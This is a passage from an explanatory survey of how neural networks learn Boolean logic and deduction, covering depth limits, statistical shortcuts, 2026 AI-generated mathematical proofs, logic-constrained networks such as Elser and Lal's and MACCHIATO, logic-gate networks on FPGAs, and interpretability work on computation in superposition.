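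A long chain doesn't always need a deep network, since one hidden layer can compute a long parity by counting the true inputs. But counting doesn't work when the order of the steps matters, as when five cups are rearranged by a list of instructions. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that finding the final order of the cups is as hard as evaluating Boolean formulas in general. If networks of fixed depth, with polynomially many units and weights of limited precision, could do this for lists of any length, they could also evaluate every Boolean formula of polynomial size.

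Complexity theorists usually assume that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size (TC⁰) cannot compute everything that formulas of polynomial size (NC¹) can, which they write as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. For inference with two-premise rules, such as "if B and C then D", it is enough to make the weaker assumption that these circuits cannot do everything a computer can do in polynomial time, because a fixed-depth network of polynomial size that handled chains of any length could.

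The limit on fixed-depth networks depends on these assumptions, which could be false. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted a similar assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain satisfiability problems take exponential time. The limit also applies only to networks of manageable size.

Applying the same network repeatedly avoids the limit on depth. At each step, a network following the cups needs only their current order and the next instruction. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and each instruction can be any of 120 rearrangements, so the network has 14,400 combinations to learn, however long the list of instructions is. Marcus describes an early example, Jeffrey Elman's recurrent network from 1990. At each word of a sentence, the network's input is that word and a copy of its previous hidden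 layer. It could often predict plausible next words in sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls" without explicit rules of grammar.

Errors still accumulate, as they do when a network learns from labelled intermediate steps. If each step is 99.9% accurate, a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right succeeds only about 37% of the time. A long chain therefore needs either extremely reliable steps or some way to catch errors.

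### Statistical shortcuts in deduction

A network can also appear to reason without following a chain of inference. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) trained BERT, an early Transformer language model, on logical deduction problems. BERT scored highly on new problems sampled in the same way as the training set but failed on problems sampled differently. It relied on statistical features of the problems that largely predicted the answers, and had not learned the correct reasoning function.

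A small case shows why deduction has such features. Suppose there are three statements A, B and C, A is known, and the question is whether B follows. Each problem contains a random selection of the six possible rules of the form "if X then Y".

| Number of rules given | Share of problems in which B follows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 or 6 | 100% |

Adding rules can make B follow but never stop it from following, so the share of problems in which B follows rises with the number of rules. If each number of rules from one to six is equally common, a network can be right 82.5% of the time by counting the rules and answering "yes" at three or more, without using their content. This network is wrong on every problem with three or four rules from which B does not follow.

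The 2022 paper argues that such features are inherent in logical reasoning, not a result of carelessly built datasets. They can also be countless and extremely complicated, which makes them very difficult to remove from training data. Including equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers for each number of rules would defeat the counting method, but other features would remain.

### Language models in late 2026

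Language models have since moved far beyond these results. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both show that computing the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Aaronson notes that both include versions for the proof checker Lean, which certify them to a higher standard than journals normally require. The Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) relays Anthropic's account that an internal research version of its model Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and produced the Lean code.

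A written-out chain of inference can be very long. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic models. Its Lean version has 17.4 million lines. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and nobody could correct the errors, the whole proof would be correct about once in 36 million attempts.

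In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 open problems in mathematics, including a proof, with a Lean version, of the unique games conjecture. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

These results are strong evidence that trained networks can carry out long and original chains of inference. The theorems were new, so the models cannot have memorised their proofs, and a model could not produce a proof that Lean accepts by relying on a feature such as the number of rules. The results therefore refute the idea that networks trained on data can only imitate deduction through shortcuts.

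Language models' proofs are much weaker evidence that size alone is enough. These models are Transformers, which apply the same weights at every position, and this weight sharing is one of the replies to Marcus's identity problem. They also write out intermediate steps and read them back, so they can take more steps without a deeper network. A plain MLP that answers in one pass does neither. Language models are also very large, but their proofs are not enough to separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences.

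Lean applies fixed rules of inference rather than learned ones, so a model working with it resembles the combined system that Smolensky imagined for mathematical proof. But models do not always need such a checker to find a result. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the minimum-weight network that connects a set of points. By their account, OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with minimal human input, and they then verified the work themselves.

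Mathematicians also have the advantage of being able to state a theorem and its assumptions exactly, so a checker can test a proof however unfamiliar it is. The benefits office's network, by contrast, has only past decisions to learn from. A checker could confirm that an approval follows from "unemployed OR disabled", but it could not confirm that the office meant to exclude non-residents.

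## Networks built from explicit logic compared with ordinary training

In 2026, two groups tested whether explicit logic is necessary by comparing networks restricted to logical operations with ordinary MLPs trained on the same examples of random Boolean rules. The restricted networks sometimes did much better, but one group's also did much worse on other rules. Neither group tried a much larger MLP.

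### A minimum margin for every unit

Elser and Lal train networks in which each unit outputs the sign of its weighted sum of inputs, either +1 or −1. In their coding, −1 means false, the reverse of the Fourier convention. One extra input, fixed at −1, replaces the usual bias term.

The logic comes from a second requirement, which keeps the sum away from zero. If a unit has m inputs, the squares of its weights must add up to m, and the absolute value of the sum must be at least √(m/σ) on every training example, where σ is chosen by the user. Elser and Lal prove that a unit can then depend on at most σ of its inputs, provided that it has received every combination of values of those inputs during training.

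They mostly set σ to 3. With 32 ordinary inputs and the fixed one, the squared weights add up to 33, and the weighted sum must be at least √11, or about 3.32, in absolute value. If three weights are equal in size and the rest are 0, each of the three is about 3.32. Three values of ±1 can't cancel completely, so the smallest possible sum is also 3.32, which just meets the requirement. Five equal weights of 2.57 could give a sum of only 2.57, and two equal weights could cancel to 0, so neither arrangement meets it.

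A unit can therefore only copy one input or take the majority of three, with a negative weight acting as NOT. If one of the three is the fixed "false" input, the majority is true only when the other two are both true, so the unit computes AND. A negative weight on the fixed input makes it count as "true", and the unit computes OR. A deep network can combine these operations to compute any Boolean function.

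### Training by projections

Gradient descent cannot train such units directly, because a small change in a weight usually leaves an output of +1 or −1 unchanged. Elser and Lal instead search for values that satisfy two sets of constraints. They give each training example its own copy of the network, including the weights. The local constraints apply separately to each unit in each copy, and require its inputs, weights and output to obey the sign rule and the margin. The agreement constraints require each unit's output to equal the input it supplies to other units, and all the copies to have the same weights.

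Each constraint is easy to satisfy alone with a projection, which makes the smallest change needed. The projection for the local constraint works on each unit separately, while the one for the agreement constraint mostly takes averages. Satisfying both constraints at once is hard, and alternating between the two projections can get stuck.

Alternating projections can fail to find a solution even in the plane. Suppose the local constraint allows only the points (0, 1) and (2, 0), and the agreement constraint allows only the horizontal axis. The solution is (2, 0), the only point that satisfies both. But from (0, 0), alternating projections go to (0, 1), the nearer allowed point, then back to (0, 0), and repeat this forever.

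Elser and Lal use a rule called reflect-reflect-relax, which descends from an image-reconstruction algorithm of the early 1980s. If P and Q are the local and agreement projections, it replaces the current point z with

z + β × (Q(2P(z) − z) − P(z)),

where β is a step size. In the example, with β = 1, the search moves from (0, 0) to (0, −1) and then to (0, −2). From there (2, 0) is nearer than (0, 1), so the next step leads to (2, −2), where both projections give the solution.

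One iteration takes about as much computation as a pass of gradient descent through all the examples. Nobody has proved that the search always succeeds quickly, and such a proof is unlikely, because NP-complete problems have constraints of this kind and probably have no fast general method.

### Random circuits from a few hundred examples

The main test uses two random circuits, each with 32 inputs, 32 outputs and five layers. On average, half the units in each circuit copy a value from the layer below. The rest compute AND or OR in one circuit and the majority of three values in the other, with random negations throughout. The learner receives each circuit's inputs and outputs but not the values computed in between.

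Elser and Lal count circuits to estimate how many examples are enough. About 2²⁴⁶⁷ circuits have this form, but reordering or negating hidden units gives each one at least 2⁵⁹⁹ equivalent versions, so identifying the function takes about 1,868 bits. Because the output bits are far from independent, each example provides only about 10.6 bits for the AND/OR circuit and 14.2 for the majority circuit, so the estimates are 176 and 132 examples.

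The results fit these estimates. Constrained networks trained on 128 examples got many output bits wrong on new inputs. With 256 or more examples, their accuracy was approaching 100% when the runs ended after a million iterations.

The ordinary MLP had ReLU units and the same layer sizes, and trained for a million steps. With 256 examples from the majority circuit, it fitted every training label but typically got only 74.3% of the output bits right on new inputs. Fewer than one output string in 400 was entirely correct. Smaller training batches made almost no difference.

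Elser and Lal also tried four gradient-trained variants to check whether binary values alone explained the gap. The best, which had ordinary weights and hidden outputs of ±1, improved from 69.2% with 128 examples to 84.8% with 512. A variant that also had binary weights stayed below 68%. None of these networks limits the number of inputs per unit, so such a limit is a more likely source of the advantage than binary values.

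Elser and Lal describe their MLP results as baselines because they used a standard network and optimiser, neither adapted to circuits. They also stress that the success of their own method depends on the choice of model. The network they trained with it had the same depth and width as the target circuit, and its units could compute little except the target's gates.

The baseline MLP is also a weak test of the argument from size, because it had layers of 32 units and only about 5,300 weights and constants. Width helped in Edelman and colleagues' tests on sparse parity, so an MLP with thousands of units per layer might do better here too. The experiment is good evidence that explicit logic can recover a circuit from close to the minimum number of examples, but weaker evidence that no MLP of any size could do the same.

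### When gradient descent benefits from sparsity

A second test uses Rule 30, a cellular automaton. Sixteen cells form a ring, and each cell's new value is its left neighbour XOR (itself OR its right neighbour). The constrained network appeared to need about 96 examples to learn one step of the rule.

Here gradient descent came close to matching it once Elser and Lal added a penalty that encourages each unit to have a few large weights. The main text of their paper gives 100% test accuracy from 96 examples, and the supplement gives 98.8%. As in grokking, the network fitted the training examples first, and the penalty led it to the rule only much later. The same penalty did not help enough on the random circuits, where the outputs depend on several layers of hidden operations. On two steps of Rule 30, where each output depends on five inputs, the MLP had difficulty fitting even its training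 data.

A stricter version of the penalty failed. After every gradient step, it kept only the three largest weights of each unit and set the rest to 0. The network fitted at most 66% of the training bits and got at most 56% of the test bits right, although a similar limit on units helps when training the constrained networks. Gradient descent did better when the weights could start dense and become sparse later.

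### MACCHIATO

Ghoukasian and Kratsios use a method called MACCHIATO to find a circuit before they build a network. MACCHIATO relies on ESPRESSO, a standard program that looks for a short DNF formula matching a truth table. Running ESPRESSO on every input at once soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, so MACCHIATO runs it on small tables.

1. For each input, find all pairs of training examples that differ only in that input. The share of pairs with different labels estimates the input's influence.
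2. Select the inputs with the highest influence, up to a limit K.
3. Group the examples by their values on the selected inputs, and give each combination the majority label of its group. Combinations with a tie or no examples stay open.
4. Have ESPRESSO find a formula for this table. It can fill in the open entries however it likes to keep the formula short.
5. Mark the examples that the formula gets wrong, and repeat the procedure with these marks as the new labels. XOR combines each new formula with the earlier ones, because XOR with "true" flips an answer and XOR with "false" leaves it alone.
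6. Stop when no errors or influential inputs remain, or after 20 rounds, and translate the formulas into ReLU modules.

For the rule x₁ XOR (x₂ AND x₃), with all eight rows as examples and K = 2, MACCHIATO first selects x₁, because flipping it always changes the answer. Flipping x₂ or x₃ changes the answer half the time, and MACCHIATO breaks ties by order, so it also selects x₂. The answer equals x₁ when x₂ is false, but also depends on x₃ when x₂ is true, so the votes tie and two entries are left undecided. The shortest formula that fits is x₁. It is wrong exactly when x₂ and x₃ are both true, so the second round selects those two inputs and finds x₂ AND x₃. Combining the two formulas with XOR gives the original rule.

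### Wins and losses against trained MLPs

Ghoukasian and Kratsios compared MACCHIATO with ESPRESSO alone and with MLPs that had the same layer sizes as the network MACCHIATO produced. The targets were juntas with random truth tables, and each accuracy is an average over 20 targets.

| Relevant inputs | Examples | K | MACCHIATO | Trained ReLU MLP | ESPRESSO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 | 500 | 6 | 79.8% | 72.1% | 77.8% |
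| 8 of 12 | 1,000 | 6 | 84.2% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| 6 of 12 | 1,000 | 4 | 84.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 of 15 | 500 | 6 | 69.1% | 62.5% | 65.1% |
| 8 of 15 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% | 83.9% |
| 8 of 15 | 4,000 | 6 | 83.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 of 20 | 4,000 | 6 | 76.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 15 of 20 | 32,768 | 10 | 60.6% | 57.7% | 57.1% |
| 8 of 23 | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 93.2% | 100% |
| 8 of 20 | all rows | 6 | 91.8% | 100% | did not finish |
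| 10 of 21 | all rows | 8 | 90.4% | 100% | did not finish |

MACCHIATO's one outstanding result, 99.3%, is about the highest accuracy possible with 1,000 random examples, and it came from the only test in which K equals the number of relevant inputs. With 4,000 examples but K = 6, accuracy on the same kind of rule was 83.8%. Even with every row of the truth table available, MACCHIATO reached only 91.8% on 20 inputs.

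Much of this loss comes from the choice of K rather than from the use of explicit logic. With correct labels, flipping an irrelevant input never changes the answer, so the input's estimated influence is exactly zero and MACCHIATO excludes it however large K is. Setting K to 8 or more would probably have removed most of the errors in the tests with 4,000 examples and 15 or 20 inputs. K limits the size of the tables, but a table for eight inputs has only 256 entries.

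The method has a more basic difficulty with many inputs, because it needs pairs of examples that differ in just one input, and these are rare among random examples. With T examples and n inputs, the expected number of such pairs for each input is about T²/2ⁿ⁺¹. This gives about 15 pairs for 1,000 examples and 15 inputs, but only about one for 4,000 examples and 23 inputs, where accuracy fell to 60.7%. For 50 inputs, an expected one pair per input requires about 47 million examples, far more than Gaussian elimination needs to learn a parity.

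Selecting the right inputs matters more than the logical formulas. When Ghoukasian and Kratsios replaced the influence ranking with a random choice of eight inputs out of 15, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 53.8%. ESPRESSO alone, which also produces explicit logic, reached only 83.9% on that test.

The trained MLP caught up with MACCHIATO when given more data. On rules with eight relevant inputs out of 15, the MLP's accuracy rose from 72.7% with 1,000 examples to 100% with 4,000. If the different layer sizes in the two tests didn't matter, the MLP needed at most four times as many examples to match MACCHIATO.

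However, the layer sizes may well have affected the MLP's result. When MACCHIATO selects all eight relevant inputs in its first round, its formula fits every training example and the procedure stops, so the last two hidden layers of the resulting network have two units and one unit. That is enough for a network whose weights come from a finished circuit, but the MLP had to learn the rule through the same narrow layers. The 72.7% is therefore weak evidence about large MLPs.

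The theory gives no firmer guarantee at this scale. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that MACCHIATO's error shrinks with more examples, provided it can estimate influences reliably and learns each correction from new examples. But for one correction learned from 1,000 examples, with eight of 15 inputs relevant, the bound on the error at 99% confidence is about 52% even if its unspecified constant is 1, which is no better than guessing.

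Which method is faster also depends on the test. On the test where MACCHIATO did best, it took 0.25 seconds and the MLP took 8 seconds. With 15 relevant inputs out of 20, MACCHIATO took 26 seconds and the MLP took nearly 10 minutes. But when given all 1,048,576 rows of a 20-input table, MACCHIATO took 14 minutes, while the MLP learned the whole table in 8 seconds with a single pass through the data. ESPRESSO alone had not finished that test after three hours.

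### Networks of logic gates

Differentiable logic-gate networks, which Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, learn explicit logic by gradient descent. Each unit must end up as one of 16 logic gates, which are the Boolean functions of two inputs. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains the two changes that make gradient descent possible. The first extends each gate to values between 0 and 1, so that a AND b becomes a × b. The second gives each unit 16 adjustable numbers, which determine a probability for each gate. During training, the unit outputs the average of all 16 gates, weighted by these probabilities. After training, it keeps only the most probable gate.

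This last step can change the network's answers. For example, a unit that is 60% AND and 40% OR outputs 0.4 during training when one input is true and the other is false. Once it becomes a pure AND gate, it outputs 0 for the same inputs, but later units have adapted to 0.4.

In practice, the loss in accuracy is often small. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 52.0% to 50.7% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, for networks not tuned to that task. *LILogic Net* (2025), which also learns which outputs to connect to each gate, reports a loss below 0.1 percentage points by the end of training, when nearly every unit has converged to a single gate.

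Training takes a lot of memory and computation because each two-input gate needs 16 numbers that the finished network discards. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) use a more compact description that makes the model four times smaller and the backward pass up to 1.86 times faster. Training also converges in 8.5 times fewer steps.

Parity is still hard for such a network to learn, even when XOR is one of its gates. The network learns from gradients, so the statistical query bound applies, and an XOR gate does not help until the network has found which inputs to combine.

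### Accuracy and speed on photographs

Most researchers who build gate networks care more about speed than about learning from fewer examples. A programmable chip called an FPGA consists of small lookup tables, each of which can hold any Boolean function of a few bits. A network made of such tables can run on the chip without multiplication.

Accuracy long remained a problem. Petersen and colleagues reached 86.29% on CIFAR-10 in 2024 with 61 million gates, according to *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026), which adds that training the connections should reduce that number considerably. Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026) report in *ResoLUT* that this is still the most accurate logic network trained from scratch. They attribute the accuracy problem to depth. Any gate that does more than pass on an input discards some information,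 so deeper layers receive less of it. The gradients that reach the early layers also shrink towards zero.

Fojcik and colleagues reached 95.66% by first training an ordinary ResNet, an image classifier in which each block of layers adds a correction to a running signal. They then replaced its layers one at a time with layers of four-input lookup tables, training each new layer to reproduce the output of the one it replaced. The original weights determined which inputs each table read, so training only had to fill in the tables.

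The converted network still adds up the tables' outputs and keeps the running signal as whole numbers, so it is not pure logic. Converting a 32-layer network lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, by 3.2 percentage points with the running signal and 15.8 without it.

This method needs ordinary training and then a conversion, so it takes more computation to train than the ResNet alone. The benefit comes when the network is in use, where a compact version classifies 189,000 images per second on one FPGA with 90.04% accuracy.

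Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) prioritise speed even more in *PixLUT*. Their network uses about 264,000 lookup tables. It classifies a CIFAR-10 image in 59 nanoseconds and processes 204 million images per second, but its accuracy is only 74.9%. An earlier design with conventional arithmetic on a different chip reached 90.9% at 122,000 images per second. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, PixLUT classifies 11.1% of images correctly.

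This method also uses ordinary training by gradient descent to learn the function for each convolutional table. Each table starts as a small network of ReLU units with at most six bits of input. Once the network is trained, Soegeng and colleagues run it on every possible input and store the outputs in a truth table, which computes the same function faster.

The most accurate logic network was derived from an ordinary one, which supports the argument from size as a claim about learning. The results also show why someone might want explicit logic after training. But the tests used photographs, which have no known Boolean rule, so they don't show whether either kind of network would recover one.

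### Learning from parities

*Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (Pavlov, 2026) builds logical functions from the Fourier expansion. The network calculates parities of its inputs, multiplies each by −1, 0 or +1, adds the results and outputs the sign. For example, if −1 means true and +1 means false, the sign of 1 + a + b − ab is a AND b, because the sum is twice AND's Fourier expansion.

With two inputs, gradient descent found the right weights for AND and OR in under 500 steps and for XOR in about 3,000. With three inputs, it averaged only 76% accuracy, so Pavlov instead checked all 6,561 possible weight settings and found suitable weights for each of the 256 functions. For ten functions of four inputs, Pavlov calculated the Fourier coefficients from the full truth table, rounded them, and corrected the rounded values by random search. Because the learner had access to every row, these exact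 results show that suitable weights exist and can be found, but they don't test whether the functions can be learned from only some of the rows.

The tests on 16 inputs used samples, and the results were much weaker. The method included only parities of up to three inputs, so it lacked the only useful term for a parity of four inputs and scored about 48% on it. On majority, the simplest estimate of the coefficients gave 72.4%. A version that assumed the order of the inputs doesn't matter reached 85.7%, while the same procedure without that assumption reached only 47.4%.

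Pavlov also trained an MLP on the two-input functions. Its score was perfect until Pavlov rounded it to discrete values, which lowered the score by 43.75 percentage points. This is a reason to use built-in logic when the final circuit must be discrete, but the MLP can run without rounding, so the drop is not evidence that it failed to learn the functions.

### Choosing a restriction before seeing the rule

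More examples do not help if a learner's built-in logic cannot express the true rule. Pavlov's limit of three inputs per parity is the clearest example. Eligibility rules that combine a few known fields with AND and OR would suit either Elser and Lal's gates or MACCHIATO's small tables. For photographs, researchers have had more success training an ordinary network first and converting it to logic afterwards.

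A poor choice of network can show up during training. Elser and Lal measure the distance between their two constraints, which is zero when a network satisfies both. On the complete multiplication table for 3-bit numbers, a network with three hidden layers of 12 units reached a solution after about 500,000 iterations. With two hidden layers, the distance stayed above zero, which suggests that no solution of that size exists. Training does not expose a poor choice in this way when an oversized MLP can fit any labels.

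Wrong labels can also make the constraints impossible to satisfy, so the warning does not identify the cause. Elser and Lal suggest letting the search flip a small share of the labels, which would also identify the suspect ones. A successful fit does not prove that the restriction was right either. With too few examples, their networks satisfied nearly all the constraints for the random circuits sooner than with more data, but still gave wrong outputs for new inputs.

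## Reading the logic inside a trained network

A network that MACCHIATO builds from a circuit is readable because every group of units has a known function, whereas ordinary training produces only a list of weights. Premise 5, that people can find and fix a network's errors, is easier to satisfy if they can interpret those weights. Interpreting them here means recovering which intermediate propositions the network computes and how it combines them. This is difficult because the same units can help compute many propositions, and because several logical descriptions can fit one network equally well.

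### Matching the outputs and recovering the steps

A formula that matches a small network's outputs is easy to get. With ten inputs, a computer can run the network on all 1,024 input combinations and use ESPRESSO to condense the resulting truth table into a formula. But the formula doesn't show how the network computes the function. The two XOR networks built earlier would give the same formula, although only one has a unit for "both inputs are true".

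The difference is larger for parity. In the ReLU module for the parity of 20 inputs, each hidden unit is on when the number of true inputs exceeds that unit's threshold, so the intermediate propositions are "at least one input is true", "at least two inputs are true" and so on. A chain of 19 XOR gates computes the same function, but its intermediate propositions are the parities of the first two inputs, the first three and so on, none of which the ReLU module computes. Faults also affect the two differently. Deleting the module's last hidden unit changes the answer on one row in a million, while an XOR gate stuck at "false" changes it on half the rows.

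Attempts to recover the steps predate the current field. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point to 1990s work by Giles, Omlin and others, who described the internal mechanisms of recurrent networks as finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. To compute parity from digits that arrive one at a time, it needs two states, "odd so far" and "even so far". Unlike a formula for the outputs, this kind of description is a claim about what the hidden layer keeps track of.

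### Superposition

A feature is any property of the input, such as "x₁ and x₂ are both true". In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity. A reader therefore cannot label the hidden units one at a time, because the units do not each compute a single proposition.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the smallest case, two features and one neuron, to show that the method of reading matters. Suppose the neuron's value is +1 when only feature A is present, −1 when only B is present, and 0 when neither is. A ReLU applied to this value recovers A, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers B. When both features are present, their contributions cancel and both readings are wrong. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, this happens once in 10,000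 inputs. A purely linear reading does much worse, leaving at least half the variance of each feature unexplained.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Superposition is one possible cause, but polysemantic neurons alone do not prove that a network uses it. For example, two neurons with the values A + B and A − B each respond to features A and B, even though there are as many neurons as features and half the sum of the two values is exactly A.

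### Every pairwise AND from shared neurons

A network must compute new features as well as store existing ones. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study this computation with a task in which the network receives m true/false inputs and must make the AND of every pair available. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious solution gives each pair its own unit, such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for x₁ and x₂.

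Their alternative uses far fewer neurons when only a few inputs are true at once. Each neuron takes a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 on each and a constant of −1, so its value is the number of true inputs in its subset minus 1, or 0 if none are true. To read x₁ AND x₂, one averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

For example, if there are 10,000 neurons and each reads any given input with probability 5%, a neuron reads about 50 of the 1,000 inputs, and about 25 neurons read both inputs in any given pair. If x₁ and x₂ are the only true inputs, all 25 neurons that read both have the value 1, so their average is also 1. Other true inputs sometimes fall into the same subsets and distort the average, which researchers call interference.

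| State of x₁ and x₂ | Average reading, 3 inputs true in total | Average reading, 20 inputs true in total |
|---|---|---|
| both true | 1.05 | 1.90 |
| one true | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| neither true | 0.01 | 0.36 |

With three true inputs, a threshold of ½ separates the cases almost every time. With 20 true inputs, the readout for a pair with one true member is 0.95, nearly the same as for a true pair with no interference. The method therefore needs sparse inputs. In rows drawn at random from a truth table, half of the inputs are true on average, so this kind of sharing would not work for the parity and junta problems in the earlier sections.

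Hänni and colleagues require every reading to be within a chosen error ε of the correct 0 or 1, for every pair and every sparse input. This is stricter than requiring only that some threshold separate the true cases from the false ones. Accurate readings can serve as inputs to further logical operations, but a later layer may be unable to combine the features if the gap around the threshold can be arbitrarily small.

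They prove that the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m, but the power is large. Their proof uses about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons. For an error ε of 0.1, leaving out constants, this is fewer than one neuron per pair only above about 400,000 inputs. The theorem describes growth and doesn't show that sharing saves neurons in a small network, although the 10,000-neuron example suggests that sharing needs far fewer neurons when occasional errors are allowed.

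When the inputs are in superposition, the network needs more width. The paper's abstract gives a width of about m^(2/3) neurons and its theorem gives about √m, both far below the number of pairs. Hänni and colleagues also add layers that correct accumulated errors, which lets a deep network of width d imitate sparse Boolean circuits of width about d^1.5.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable before any training. To read x₁ AND x₂, one adds the activations of the neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the rest. When both inputs are true, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel, so the total is positive. When only one is true, the two groups balance on average. They take this as a sign that real networks may use such constructions. The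 theorem also means that being able to read an AND from a layer doesn't show that the network learned it or uses it.

### How many propositions a layer can compute

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds on this kind of sharing. They compared the number of possible tasks with the number of possible weight settings, as in the counting argument for truth tables. Suppose a network must compute a list of 1,000 ANDs, each taking two of the same 1,000 inputs. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying each AND takes about 19 bits, and the whole list takes about 18,900. If the weights form one square matrix and hold eight bits each, the layer needs at least 49 neurons. For a million two-input ANDs on a million inputs, it needs at least 2,204.

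In general, computing m′ outputs takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons. This bound holds for any activation function, even if only two inputs are ever true at once and even if the network may make some errors. Adler and Shavit also construct an MLP that comes close to the bound, with about √m′ × log m′ neurons, a fixed number of layers and no errors, as long as the number of true inputs stays below a fixed limit.

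Adler and Shavit count different things from Hänni and colleagues, whose network makes half a million ANDs available with far fewer neurons per output than Adler and Shavit's bound seems to allow. Because that network offers every pair, it doesn't have to record which ANDs were chosen. The reading weights determine which AND is used, and Hänni and colleagues leave those weights out of the count. Adler and Shavit require the network itself to deliver the chosen ANDs, in compressed form, to the next layer.

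The construction depends on how many outputs each input affects. When each input appears in only a few ANDs, the network routes it to channels assigned to particular ANDs, and these channels can share neurons. ORs are harder because a single true input that belongs to 1,000 ORs makes all 1,000 outputs true. The outputs are then no longer sparse, and Adler and Shavit show that a network cannot compute such ORs in superposition.

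A layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n sparse features, although the number it can store grows exponentially with n. This bound helps people who read networks because it limits the list of possible propositions, which once seemed to have no practical limit. For 1,000 neurons, the list has roughly 145,000 entries, leaving out constants, and a computer could check them all.

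### What small trained networks do

The constructions show what weights could compute. To see what networks learn in practice, Newgas (2025) trained them on the pairwise-AND task in *Compressed Computation*. The main setting had 100 inputs, three of them true at a time, and 1,000 hidden ReLU units to compute all 4,950 ANDs, with a separate layer of weights to read out the answers. In the random-subset construction, each neuron is unconnected to most inputs, but the trained network was dense, with every neuron connected to every input and every output.

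The solution is simple enough to follow by hand. Each neuron gives every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs get which weight. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, one for each pair of weights. With a constant of 0.05 and no interference, their values are as follows.

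| Group of neurons | Neither input true | Only x₁ true | Only x₂ true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weights 0.1 and 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 (weights 0.1 and −0.25) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 (weights −0.25 and 0.1) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C (weights −0.25 and −0.25) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output: 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is AND. Other combinations of the same four groups give any other function of the two inputs. For instance, (20/3) × (B1 + B2 − 2C) is XOR. The output weights determine which operation the network performs, so a person who studied only the hidden units could not identify it.

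This network is hard to explain by labelling neurons one by one, because each neuron contributes a little to all 4,950 ANDs, and removing it adds a little noise to all of them. But the whole network has a short and exact description, which Newgas found by examining what all the neurons together do for one pair. The solution appeared even with 4,950 hidden units, enough to give each pair its own. It broke down when more inputs were true. From about ten true inputs out of 100, some networks, especially narrow ones, added the two inputs instead, returning about 0.4 for one true input and 0.8 for two.

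Other trained networks may share their neurons more selectively. Adler and Shavit report that, in their later work, ordinary gradient descent produced the kind of channels their construction uses.

### How the loss function changes the answer

A second toy task led to a dispute. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 sparse inputs, which were numbers between −1 and 1 rather than true/false values. The obvious solution is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. Each ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 is about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed all 100 functions with its 50 neurons.

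Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the design. A connection that carried the inputs past the hidden layer also mixed them slightly, so the network was in effect learning ReLU(x) plus a small weighted sum of other inputs. They separated the two parts and varied the mixing. Increasing the mixing from zero reduced the error, up to a point. Without mixing, the network did no better than the obvious solution on sparse inputs. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training on clean labels, it immediately lost its advantage, so the mixing had not merely helped training find a better solution.

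This result concerns the ReLU task and does not undermine Newgas's circuit, because the AND task had no such connection. But it shows that a low error can be mistaken for evidence of superposition when there is none.

Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on that critique, and Ferreira da Silva then trained a network that likely does perform computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), they removed the extra connection and trained the same kind of network to reduce the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well.

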